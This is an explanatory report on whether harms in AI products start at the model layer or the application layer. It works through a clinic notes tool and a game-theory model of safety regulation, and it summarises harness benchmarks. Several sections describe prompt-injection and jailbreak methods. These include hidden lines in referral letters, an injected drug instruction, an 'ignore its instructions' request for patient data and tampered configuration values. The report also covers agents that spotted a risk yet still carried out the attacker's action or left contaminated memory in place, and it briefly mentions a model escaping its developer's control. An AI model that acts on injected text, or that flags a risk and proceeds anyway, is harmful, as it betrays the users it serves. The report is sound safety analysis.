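# Attacks and accidents at the model layer and the application layer of AI products

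## What the model layer and the application layer are

A large language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of writing, that answers text with text. Most people use these models through a product, such as a chat service, a coding assistant or a search box for a company's files. The model provider is the organisation that trains a general-purpose model and releases it or sells access to it. The application developer is whoever builds a product on a model. These are often different companies, but one company can be both.

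The model layer consists of the trained model and what its provider controls about it: the training data, the training itself, the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds) and the built-in refusals. The application layer is everything around the model that makes it a product: instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, an interface and ordinary software. This two-layer division is a simplification that leaves some things out, but it is enough for asking where a given harm began. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that publishes security guidance, uses five layers in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), with separate ones for the hosting platform, the data and the organisation that uses the product.

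### One request through one product

In a hypothetical example, a small software company sells clinics a tool that summarises doctors' notes. Ten minutes before an appointment, a doctor opens a patient's file and asks for a one-page summary that lists all the patient's current drugs.

The application adds a system prompt before that request. This contains the developer's standing instructions to write for a clinician, list every current drug and invent nothing. The developer can change it in a minute. The doctor normally never sees the system prompt, so a badly worded instruction is noticeable only when a summary seems wrong. The developer learns of the problem through complaints or its own tests.

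Next, the application searches the clinic's database and pastes the relevant notes, letters and test results below the request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Several parties share control of this step. The developer wrote the search, the clinic keeps the records, and outsiders wrote much of the text in them. If the search misses a letter discontinuing a drug, the model will produce a good summary of an incomplete file. A doctor who knows the patient may catch the error, but the model's provider cannot, because nothing went wrong on its side.

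The whole bundle then goes to the host, which runs the model on its servers. The host may be the provider, a cloud company, or the clinic itself. Hosts notice crashes and delays much more easily than a drop in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded the answers of Claude, the model that Anthropic trains and serves. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that one of them, a routing error, affected up to 16% of requests. The programmer and blogger Willison quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting, and that its privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic had these problems even though it controlled both the model and the servers, and the developer of the notes tool would have had less information to work with.

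The model turns the text into a draft. Its provider alone determined the weights. The developer and the clinic see only the model's input and output, so they can't find out why it took "d/c" to mean "discharged" when the doctor meant "discontinued". The provider could investigate, but it usually hasn't seen the note.

Sometimes the draft needs something that is not in the bundle, such as this morning's blood results. The model can only request them, and the harness, the software through which a model reads files, calls tools and takes actions, controls what happens to that request. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) writes such a system as S = (M, H, E), where M is the model, H is the harness and E is the environment, meaning the files and databases that actions can change. At turn t, the harness builds an observation from the environment's state s_t and passes it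 to the model. The model returns text and perhaps an action request a_t. The harness checks the request and carries it out if the rules permit, and the environment moves to state s_{t+1}, from which the next turn starts. The developer writes the harness or uses an existing one, and its logs can show every action. Separating H from M is useful because the same model carries different risks in different harnesses. If the notes tool gives the model no permission to write, the model cannot overwrite a patient's record, whatever text it produces.

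Finally, an output filter, which either the developer or the host may supply, removes identity numbers and blocks certain kinds of content. The doctor can see anything the filter lets through, but if it removes too much, only a gap is left. The doctor sees the finished text but none of the software that produced it.

Real products are often longer chains than this. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), one query in enterprise software often passes through separate model calls for a safety check, classification, query rewriting, answering and formatting. Neumann and Singh (2026) note in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party can usually see and control only the components it manages, and that typically no one can observe them all.

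### Accidents, attacks and the terms around them

An accident is harm that nobody intended and no adversary caused. For example, a search for a patient's notes returns those of another patient with the same surname, and the doctor prescribes based on them. An attack is harm that an adversary causes by manipulating the model or the application.

The most important attack on a tool of this kind is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in what the model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of the user or developer. A referral letter could contain a line in white type that tells the model to leave an allergy out of the summary. This works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* used similar injected lines, including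 one that told the model to add ibuprofen and warfarin to its answer "no matter what". Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding. The attacker in that study could append text to the system prompt, which gives more control than only being able to send a letter.

Researchers usually report such tests as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injections succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models, a rate of 94.4%. Because the researchers designed the attacks and simulated the conversations, this rate doesn't measure how often anyone attempts such attacks on a working clinic.

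A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its provider trained it to refuse. A clinic employee who gets help forging a prescription by presenting the request as a scene in a novel has jailbroken the model. The line between jailbreaks and injection is not always sharp, because users can inject too. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes a user who tells a hospital's system to ignore its instructions and list all patients with HIV, and classifies this as direct prompt injection. The difference is that this user overrides the developer's instructions, while the clinic employee gets around the provider's training.

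A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harm, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or access limits. The read-only permission in the notes tool is one example.

Developers can also alter the model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data; the notes company might use a few thousand old notes with summaries that doctors approved. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an application developer who does it is working in the model layer, and an adversary who slips tampered examples into the training data is attacking that layer. Anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a clinic could use one to keep everything on its own machines, and no record would leave the building. The clinic would then host the model itself, and CoSAI warns that organisations that do this must supply all guardrails and monitoring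 themselves. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common connection standard. The notes tool might use one to reach the laboratory's results database.

Accident or attack, model or application: the two distinctions cross, and the notes tool can suffer all four combinations.

| | Model layer | Application layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The model misreads a common abbreviation and lists a stopped drug as current | The search fetches the wrong patient's notes |
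| Attack | Someone plants documents in the provider's training data, so that a certain phrase makes the model favour one drug | Someone steals a password from badly configured software and reads the stored summaries |

The table leaves out prompt injection because it involves both layers. The letter with the white type enters through the application, which fetched and trusted it, but it succeeds through a weakness of the model. CoSAI divides accountability for a similar case, in which an injection tricks a customer-service chatbot into exposing personal data. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform is responsible for keeping its customers' processes apart, and the developer for input checks and for access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible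 for classifying the data and responding to the incident. This is a sensible way to assign repairs, but it also means that an attack can sometimes correctly be said to begin at either layer, so a count of incidents by layer will depend on which one the person counting chooses.

### How far a flaw travels

If the model misreads "d/c", the error can affect every product that feeds clinical notes to it, whereas a fault in the notes company's search that confuses two patients affects only that company's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wide reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure, since a fault in one can spread to all the applications that depend on it. Switching to another model may not help, because, as the same report notes, separately developed models can share vulnerabilities. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic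 Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also raises the concern that exploitable defects pass unnoticed from a large model to the smaller ones that developers distil from it (train on its outputs).

The rule has exceptions on the application side. Thousands of products may use the same popular harness or MCP server, and a flaw in it affects them much as a flaw in a shared model would. A widespread flaw also isn't necessarily very harmful. The misreading may cause little trouble in most products, while the confused search exposes real records, because the application holds the records and permissions.

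The supply relationships through which faults can spread are fairly well documented. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships between some 9,700 organisations. They argue that a local shock can become system-wide where a few actors control a flow of models or computing power. Their data cover who supplies whom but do not include a count of failures.

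### When one component upsets another

Harm can also arise when no single component is faulty. Neumann and Singh call this a cascade, in which components pass inputs and outputs along and the effects accumulate. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combination as a mental health crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and an open-weight model writes a therapeutic reply to match. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report. The notes tool could go wrong in the same way if its filter blocks text about self-harm and a patient's history includes an overdose. The summary would omit the overdose even though the filter worked as designed. Neumann and Singh illustrate the concept but don't measure how often cascades happen.

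Researchers have measured one kind of cascade, in which a provider changes a model and this affects the applications built on it. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the makers of a business search product had tuned their prompts until every test passed on an older version of GPT-4. On two newer models, 98% and 97.3% of the tests passed, and the few failures were enough to break the automated checks through which the company releases its software. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found across several model families that an update can raise overall accuracy and still worsen individual cases. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models and saw the most drift in structured output, the kind that other software has to parse, while database and login code stayed stable. Their test was small and done manually through a web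 page, and they could not always distinguish the effects of a changed model from ordinary randomness.

Providers also switch old models off. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved applications off retired models, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Not all of these late changes fixed broken products; coders classed only 40% of the genuine ones as repairs to a product in use. Some failures were silent, as when one application kept answering but identified every dog as a golden retriever. Applications with a fine-tuned model needed a median of 693 new lines of code, against 6 for those that only sent prompts, because the old tuning was useless with the new model.

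### Where the division fits badly

System prompts belong to the application layer by the definition above, but how closely a model follows them depends on its training, and providers add their own safety instructions. CoSAI assigns responsibility for those built-in instructions to the model provider in every arrangement. It assigns responsibility for the ordinary system prompt to the customer when the customer builds on a rented platform, and to the application developer when the customer buys a finished product. It lists responsibility for retrieved documents on a rented platform as "shared".

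Hosts belong to neither layer. In Microsoft's scheme, the platform that runs the model also filters harmful inputs and outputs, so a clinic's summary may pass through a safeguard that neither the provider nor the developer wrote. The Claude bugs reached users through model serving. A developer who had changed nothing could easily have blamed the model or their own prompt. It is reasonable to count serving as part of the model layer when the provider hosts its own model. Otherwise, the host needs to be named separately.

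Some companies work at both layers. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. If a permissions mistake caused ChatGPT to show one user another user's files, that would be an application-layer accident, even though one of the world's most experienced AI companies built the application.

The layer where a flaw sits is therefore separate from the expertise of the people who made that part. The two do tend to go together. Microsoft, for example, advises most organisations to start with finished products, and only those with deep expertise to build their own models. But a hospital group with a strong security team can build a careful application on somebody else's model, and a novice can fine-tune an open-weight model and publish the result. Providers and outside developers differ in expertise, and usually also in budget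 and access to the model, so a comparison of their products reflects all of these differences. An application-layer failure alone is not evidence that its developer lacked expertise.

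## Arguments about which layer can make a product safe

There is usually more than one place to make an AI product safer. The provider can train the model to refuse, the application developer can remove a permission, and an outsider such as an email service can block whatever still gets through. People who study or sell AI safety disagree about where the effort should go and who should be legally required to make it. They rely mostly on reasoning and partly on game theory. Reasoning can show that a measure is bound to fail in a certain situation, or that a rule could have unintended effects, but not how common the situation is.

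### What a request leaves out

*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives one argument for looking beyond the model. They point out that whether a piece of text does harm depends on what somebody does with it, and the person who asks for it can hide that from the model. If an honest user and a dishonest one type the same words, the model receives the same input. Training can't make it help only the honest user, so the provider has to choose between helping both and refusing both.

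Someone might ask a model for a short email telling a colleague in accounts that the budget closes at five and asking her to check the attached file. The request could come from a project manager or from a thief whose attachment installs malware. The model never sees the attachment, which is the harmful part. It can refuse a user who mentions phishing, but a thief can leave the word out. To stop thieves who do this, the provider would have to train the model to refuse to write ordinary work emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the defence where the email arrives, with scanners and lists of known malicious addresses, which work regardless of who or what wrote the message.

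Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds up well in this case. It implies that the defence belongs outside the model, but not necessarily in the application. A writing assistant built on the model has no more information about the attachment than the model does, unless it also sends the mail. The provider still has some responsibility, because a company that hosts a model can review the hundreds of requests that one account has made, which is much easier than judging a single request as it comes in. Narayanan and Kapoor want everyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

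Requests for weapons knowledge are a harder test. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the difficult steps for a bioterrorist are getting materials, growing cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the pathogen. Someone working through those steps would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory technique, so a provider that wanted to be sure of giving no help would have to make the model refuse all bioengineering requests.

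Even without aiming for certainty, a provider might refuse a narrow range of questions, such as how to make a particular virus spread more easily, because few people have a legitimate need for the answer and one wrong recipient could do enormous harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar tradeoff in a note on intimate images made without the subject's consent. They grant that a model can't know who consented, but they still call a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile because it burdens honest users far less than a refusal to write emails would. Missing context is therefore a serious objection to refusals only when refusing too much would heavily burden honest users. The point about the internet is also specific to the models of early 2024, and it weakens as models get better at helping with the practical laboratory problems that the essay treats as the real obstacle.

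The essay is mainly about misuse, including non-malicious misuse, such as a student handing in homework written by a model. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and to prompt injection. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, above all sexual images of children, which they want models to refuse to produce. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that training and testing models is not useless, so the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest.

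Missing context causes accidents as well as deliberate misuse, but the application is a more promising place to prevent the accidents. A thief has reason to hide information that would reveal the theft, whereas a developer whose product fails by accident usually hasn't thought to supply the context the model needed. The developer of the clinic's notes tool, for example, can prevent the mix-up of two patients with the same surname by having the software compare dates of birth before the notes reach the model.

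### The case for fixing applications

Ian Webster came to prefer the application layer after launching an application himself. In the a16z podcast interview *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (2024), he describes leading work on Clyde, a chatbot on the chat platform Discord that ran on OpenAI's models. There were so many users, he says, that a one-in-a-million failure would happen hundreds of times.

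Webster says he has since seen the same few mistakes at hundreds of companies. Developers give a model tools or a database without proper access control, so a user can get it to fetch other people's data. They trust retrieved documents even though an outsider may have planted text in them. They also fail to confine a product to its purpose; he mentions an Amazon assistant for questions about product reviews that would do a user's homework. He compares a model to a database, whose maker can't prevent the many bad decisions developers can make with it. He doesn't expect better models to remove these problems, because companies will trust them with more sensitive information.

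Webster thinks an incident of this kind is at least a thousand times more likely than the hypothetical ones that arise purely in the model. He gives no count of incidents, so the figure is best read as a strong opinion.

He also argues that few companies can employ specialised red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. He estimates that about five large AI laboratories can, and says everybody else is "left in the dark". His remedy is open-source software that automates the work. It uses a model without safety training to write malicious inputs, then searches for variations that get past the application's defences. Each developer could then measure how often its product fails and decide what failure rate to accept. A bank would presumably accept a much lower rate than Discord, which tolerated some bad answers in exchange for a livelier chatbot.

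Webster has a commercial interest in this view. He founded and runs Promptfoo, the company behind the testing tool, which may gain customers as developers worry more about flaws in their applications. The podcast belongs to a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and the interviewer was one of its general partners, who had worked with Webster at Discord. Both men criticised a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of large models, and such duties can raise costs for the kind of companies a16z invests in. Webster's description of common mistakes is specific enough to check, but his ranking of the layers needs support from someone who doesn't sell tools for testing applications.

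Some of what he reports also counts against his argument. Discord solved many of its safety problems by moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a model improvement made by the provider. The flaws he classes as critical include applications that produce material about child exploitation, the sort of content that Narayanan and Kapoor want the model itself to refuse. If only five companies can afford specialised red teams, it might be cheaper for those five to do more of the work for everybody than for thousands of small developers to learn it. Free software narrows the gap in expertise, but developers still have to understand the results and find time to act on them.

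### Danger that needs no application

Some harms could occur before anyone has built a product. A thief might steal the weights of a powerful model and use them to help make a weapon, or a model might escape its developer's control while the company is still using it internally. Rules for application developers can't prevent either, because no application developer is involved. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, base their case for duties on providers on such risks. They argue that a general-purpose model is dangerous because of its capabilities, whatever its intended use, and that the risk begins during development. For example, an AI system that ranks job applicants is risky because of that use, but the model underneath may be risky for reasons unrelated to recruitment.

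Kierans and colleagues would hold AI companies responsible for misuse of their systems, citing nuclear power as a precedent. A reactor's operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operator failed to take adequate security measures. Kierans and colleagues also want AI providers to document how they made their safety decisions, so that people outside the company can check them.

Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with much of this. A provider that can't train its model to recognise criminals can still secure the weights, monitor its customers and delay a release. The dispute is over how much extra danger a model's capabilities create. If the model adds little to what a search engine offers, heavy duties on providers do little for safety. But if it can guide a novice through the hard parts of making a weapon, downstream defences may come too late. Kierans and colleagues argue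 from other people's risk assessments and from analogy with other industries. They don't measure the danger, so their case is strongest as an explanation of why application-layer rules would leave a gap.

### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who certify aircraft and medical devices have faced a version of this question for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls their approach downstream safety, because it judges a system where people will use it. The paper uses the term upstream safety for the work large AI companies do when they test a general model for dangerous capabilities and refine it without a particular use in mind.

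A downstream analysis starts from a hazard, meaning a situation that could lead to harm, and works back to its causes. For the clinic's notes tool, one hazard is a summary that omits an allergy. The analyst would list every possible cause, such as a failed search, a misread abbreviation, an overly strict filter or a planted instruction, and then add controls so that no single failure can cause the omission. An upstream evaluation of the same model would test whether the model can help someone write malware or whether it can resist a jailbreak. The results would be nearly useless to the clinic, as would the clinic's analysis to someone worried about stolen weights.

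McDermid and colleagues have seen how hard it is to certify a part without knowing where it will be used. One of them advised on an electric car motor that manufacturers could fit at each wheel or on the rear axle, and covering all the possible arrangements was more complicated than analysing one specific car. A language model has far more possible uses, which is a good reason to doubt that its provider could ever declare it safe for every product.

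The two traditions also have different ideas of an acceptable failure rate. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas tests of language models have found that jailbreaks succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues don't conclude that the models are unacceptable, because a jailbreak can do far less harm in a tool that can only read notes than in one that can order drugs. Controlled experiments measure such differences by varying the software around a model.

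Application developers do have a disadvantage, because a downstream analysis requires knowledge of the model's design, which a developer who rents a model lacks. Suppose the notes company uses a second model to check the summaries of the first. If both models learned from the same data, or one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, they may miss the same error, which engineers call a common mode failure. The developer might think it has two safeguards when it effectively has one, and would need the provider's help to find out. McDermid and colleagues therefore want upstream testers to describe how models typically fail, in a form that downstream analysts can use for their own products. They present this as a research programme and haven't tried it on a real system.

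### A game between a provider and a specialist

A company may be able to make its product safer and still choose not to, particularly if it expects somebody else to do the work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this choice as a mathematical game. Yildirim (2026), in *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, reported that the paper was published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

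The game has two companies. The generalist, G, is a model provider, and the domain specialist, D, is an application developer that adapts the model to one field. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The provider then invests in safety, the specialist adds to it, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, they invest only in safety.

| Symbol | Meaning |
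|---|---|
| β₀ | Safety of the model when the provider hands it over |
| β₁ | Safety of the finished product, which can't be lower than β₀ |
| c₀, c₁ | How expensive safety work is for the provider and for the specialist |
| r | Revenue from each unit of final safety |
| δ | The provider's share of the revenue, between 0 and 1 |
| θ_G, θ_D | The legal floors for β₀ and for β₁ |

Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

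U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the one before. Either company can also walk away, in which case there is no product and both get zero.

The specialist moves last, so the analysis starts with its choice. Without a floor, it adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, a total of (1 − δ)r/(2c₁). The provider can predict this and contributes δr/(2c₀). If c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, so that δ is 0.5, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety of 0.50. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

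Next, the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40 and requires nothing of the provider. Products already reach 0.50, but this rule lowers safety to 0.40. If the provider contributes nothing, the specialist has to bring the product from 0 to 0.40 alone. This costs 0.16 and brings in 0.20 in revenue, so the specialist still earns 0.04, which is better than leaving the market. The provider collects its own 0.20 at no cost, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops contributing.

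Without the floor this plan would fail, because a specialist who received a model with no safety work would add only 0.25, and the provider's half of the revenue would shrink to 0.125. The law guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference, and Laufer and colleagues say it backfires because the provider takes advantage of that guarantee.

The figures for a floor of 0.40 are calculated from the paper's formulas. The paper's published example uses a floor of 0.49 and lets the companies bargain over the split. The provider ends up with 87.75% of the revenue, and safety drops by only 0.01. With an equal split, by the same formulas, every floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety. Below 0.375, the rule changes nothing because the provider earns more by contributing as before.

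But if the rules are stricter, so that the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, each company contributes 0.5 and safety doubles. Each earns 0.50, spends 0.25 and keeps 0.25, so both are better off than without any rules.

If the provider and the specialist each promised to contribute 0.5, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise. Once the provider had contributed its share, the specialist could add only 0.25 and receive a payoff of 0.3125 instead of 0.25, leaving the provider with 0.125. The provider can foresee this, so it never makes the larger investment. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each follow their own interest end up with a result that both dislike. Law can solve the problem by making the promises binding.

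The table compares five sets of rules, all with an equal split. Laufer and colleagues report the results for no rules and for floors on both companies. The results in the other three rows are calculated.

| Rule | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
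| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5, specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Yildirim concludes from the study that rules must be strict and must also cover the companies that develop models. In the row with a floor of 1 on the specialist alone, however, the product is just as safe as when the law covers both companies. The provider contributes barely enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit. In this small example, strictness determines how safe the product is, and extending the rules to the provider mainly determines who pays for that safety. But with these numbers, a floor above 2 would cost the two companies more than the product earns, so nobody would build it.

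Laufer and colleagues prove that in every one-attribute game with costs of this form, some floor on the specialist backfires, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the provider's share is larger. In a later version of the paper, the companies can also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues show that weak rules can still backfire if the market rewards some investment in both safety and performance, and if work on one doesn't make the other too much more expensive. Weak rules can backfire even when they cover both companies, if they fall mainly on the specialist, but rules for the provider alone never backfire.

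A model normally serves more than one application, and the effect can spread between them. Laufer and colleagues give a formula for several specialists, in which the provider earns revenue from all of them but pays for its safety work once. With two specialists like the one above and no rules, the provider contributes 0.50 and both products reach 0.75. If the law then requires 0.70 from only one of them, the provider's best choice is to cut its contribution to 0.25. The regulated product falls to 0.70 and the unregulated one to 0.50. This example is also arithmetic rather than taken from the paper, but it suggests that a weak rule for medical products, for instance, could make products for legal work less safe.

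The game can also represent expertise, although Laufer and colleagues don't use it that way. A developer who knows little about safety has to spend more for the same improvement, so its c₁ is higher. If c₁ rises from 1 to 2 and the split stays equal, the specialist adds only 0.125 and the product reaches 0.375. A floor of 0.30 on the specialist then leads the provider to cut its contribution from 0.25 to about 0.03. The specialist has to supply the remaining 0.27, more than twice what it did before, and earns nothing. The weak rule lowers the product's safety from 0.375 to 0.30 and shifts work to the company that is worse at it.

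### What the result depends on

In the game, safety is one number that both companies add to. This makes sense for a problem that either company can reduce, such as prompt injection. It makes less sense for Webster's open database, which model training can't close, or for a dangerous capability that a developer can't remove from a rented model. The provider's trick works only if the specialist can take over the work that the provider drops.

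The game also has no attackers. An attacker looks for the weakest part of a product, so extra effort on the strong parts may not help much. If safety equaled the weaker of the two contributions instead of their sum, a provider that contributed nothing would reduce the product's safety to zero. No specialist could then meet the floor, the provider would lose its revenue, and this kind of backfiring would disappear. The result therefore applies more directly to accidents, where one company's care can often make up for the other's carelessness, than to attacks.

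In Laufer and colleagues' game, specialists can raise safety but never lower it. They acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can damage a model's safety, especially when its weights are open, and leave this for later work. If specialists can undo the provider's safety work, a rule that applies only to the provider is less dependable than it appears in the game.

The analysis also assumes that everyone obeys the law, which requires a regulator that can measure safety and punish whoever falls short. If the provider relied on the floor of 0.40 and the specialist secretly ignored it, the product's safety would reach only 0.25, which is worse than when the floor backfires but everyone complies. A provider that expected such cheating would have less reason to cut its own contribution, so the outcome depends on how much the provider trusts the enforcement.

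A less obvious assumption is that customers pay for safety. Revenue rises with β₁, which is why the companies invest in safety before any rule requires it. If customers didn't care about safety or couldn't recognise it, the companies would contribute nothing and no floor could make things worse. Backfiring is therefore most plausible in markets such as medicine or banking, where buyers ask about safety and providers already spend money on it. The risk of backfiring is a poor argument against a modest rule in a market where providers spend nothing on safety.

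The game of Laufer and colleagues has only one provider, so it also leaves out competition. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn separately model firms racing to develop very capable AI. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a University of Chicago summary of their work, reports that each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms join. A provider under that kind of pressure might neglect safety whether or not the law covers its customers. But if a provider with many rivals left all the safety work to specialists, it could lose them to a rival, and the game doesn't allow specialists to switch.

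The numbers have no real-world units, so the game can't show which real rules would backfire. That would require measuring how safe products are without the rule and how much of that safety comes from the provider. The general warning still holds under most changes to the assumptions. A provider may respond to rules that don't apply to it, and a regulator who looks only at applications could miss the response.

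## Experiments that run the same model in different applications

Researchers measure how much the software around a model, called the harness, affects safety by running one model in several harnesses on the same tasks and counting the failures. The weights stay the same, so any differences come from the software or from chance. Researchers can also run several models in one harness to compare the models. Testing every model in every harness allows both comparisons and also shows whether a model fails unusually often in a particular harness.

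A harness is only part of an application, but it usually comes with its own system prompt, tools, memory and rules about which actions need approval. Changing the harness changes all of these at once, so a grid can show that one harness is safer than another but not why.

### Planted instructions in three harnesses

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection on agents, which are models that act through a harness. In each of its 128 cases, a user makes a legitimate request over three messages, and while working on it the agent reads a file, email or web page that contains an attacker's instruction. The attacker controls only that text, not the model, the system prompt or the tools. The tests use fake passwords, payments and email.

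Four models each ran in three harnesses: the open-source OpenClaw, Hermes from the company Nous Research, and Nanobot. Two more models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, ran only in OpenClaw, which makes 14 pairs of a model and a harness. Each pair went through every case three times. The attack success rate ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%.

The table gives the rates, in percent, for the four models that ran in all three harnesses. The means are calculated from the published rates.

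| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Mean | 55.2 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 43.5 |

GLM-5.2 changed the most, from 54.7% in OpenClaw to 12.6% in Nanobot. In one case it gave away newly changed credentials in OpenClaw but refused the corresponding request in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the hardest model to attack in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was the hardest in the other two harnesses, so a developer who chose a model based on tests in one harness could pick the wrong one for another.

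A user would often have no reason to suspect an attack, because the agents completed the user's own task in 75% to 97.6% of runs, depending on the configuration. In 59% of OpenClaw runs, the agent completed the task and the attack also succeeded or left a lasting change.

Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the runs. Bai and colleagues compared a sample of its verdicts on attack success with fixed checks of what had happened, and the two agreed 89.7% of the time. An error rate of about one in ten could hide a small difference between configurations, but it is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

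### Why configuration was the weakest phase

Bai and colleagues sorted their cases into six phases of harness use: configuring the harness, adding extensions, routine operation, storing information for later, taking consequential actions, and recovering from an incident. Attacks during configuration had the highest average success rate in all three harnesses.

In one configuration case, the user asks the agent to set up a searchable index and summarise three policy topics. The settings file contains an attacker's values, which specify a secret access token in plain text and sharing across the whole workspace. Careful and careless agents write the same summary, but the careless agent copies the attacker's values into the configuration, while the careful one leaves the token where it is protected and keeps the sharing narrow.

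This kind of attack is hard to stop because the user has already authorised the agent to change the settings. The attacker only needs to alter one value in an edit the agent was going to make anyway. An emailed instruction to send files to a stranger, by contrast, requires an extra action unrelated to the task. A harness that only checks whether the agent may edit the settings would allow both the safe edit and the dangerous one, so it would have to check the values too. Bai and colleagues based their explanation on reading a selection of runs and didn't test it by changing how a harness checks edits.

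### Noticing a risk without stopping

In OpenClaw, MiniMax M3 explicitly identified a security risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. GLM-5.2 identified a risk in 92.2% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 54.7%. GLM-5.2's two percentages add up to more than 100%, so the attack must have succeeded despite the model identifying a risk in at least 46.9% of its runs.

Part of the explanation is timing, because a warning counted as detection even if it came in the final message to the user, and by then a single payment to the wrong account could already have made the attack succeed. The agents also did not keep track of where information had come from. In some cases, an agent recognised a file as untrustworthy but stored its contents without checking after the user later described the file as approved. During incident recovery, agents often found and reported the contaminated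 memory or extension but left it in place.

A harness could make warnings more useful by blocking an action until someone has resolved the risk the model identified. It could also keep a record of each text's origin that later messages can't overwrite. It is less clear whether better detection alone would help. Across the 12 configurations in the grid, more detection went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.71), but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Bai and colleagues accounted for the model and harness.

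### Everyday tasks in five harnesses

Most failures in *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) are closer to accidents than to attacks. The 100 tasks are based on more than 10 million real requests to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant for four people or replying to a clinic about an appointment. The agent typically has to work with nearly 200 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. A few workspaces contain phishing emails, so the test also includes some attacks.

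Koc and colleagues ran twelve models in five harnesses: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Hermes, OpenClaw and Pi. They used three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each. One model couldn't run in Hermes without changes to the harness, which left 53,100 runs, all from November 2026. They graded each run for correctness and safety. In the clinic task, for example, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time, but the agent fails if it mentions the entry in its reply.

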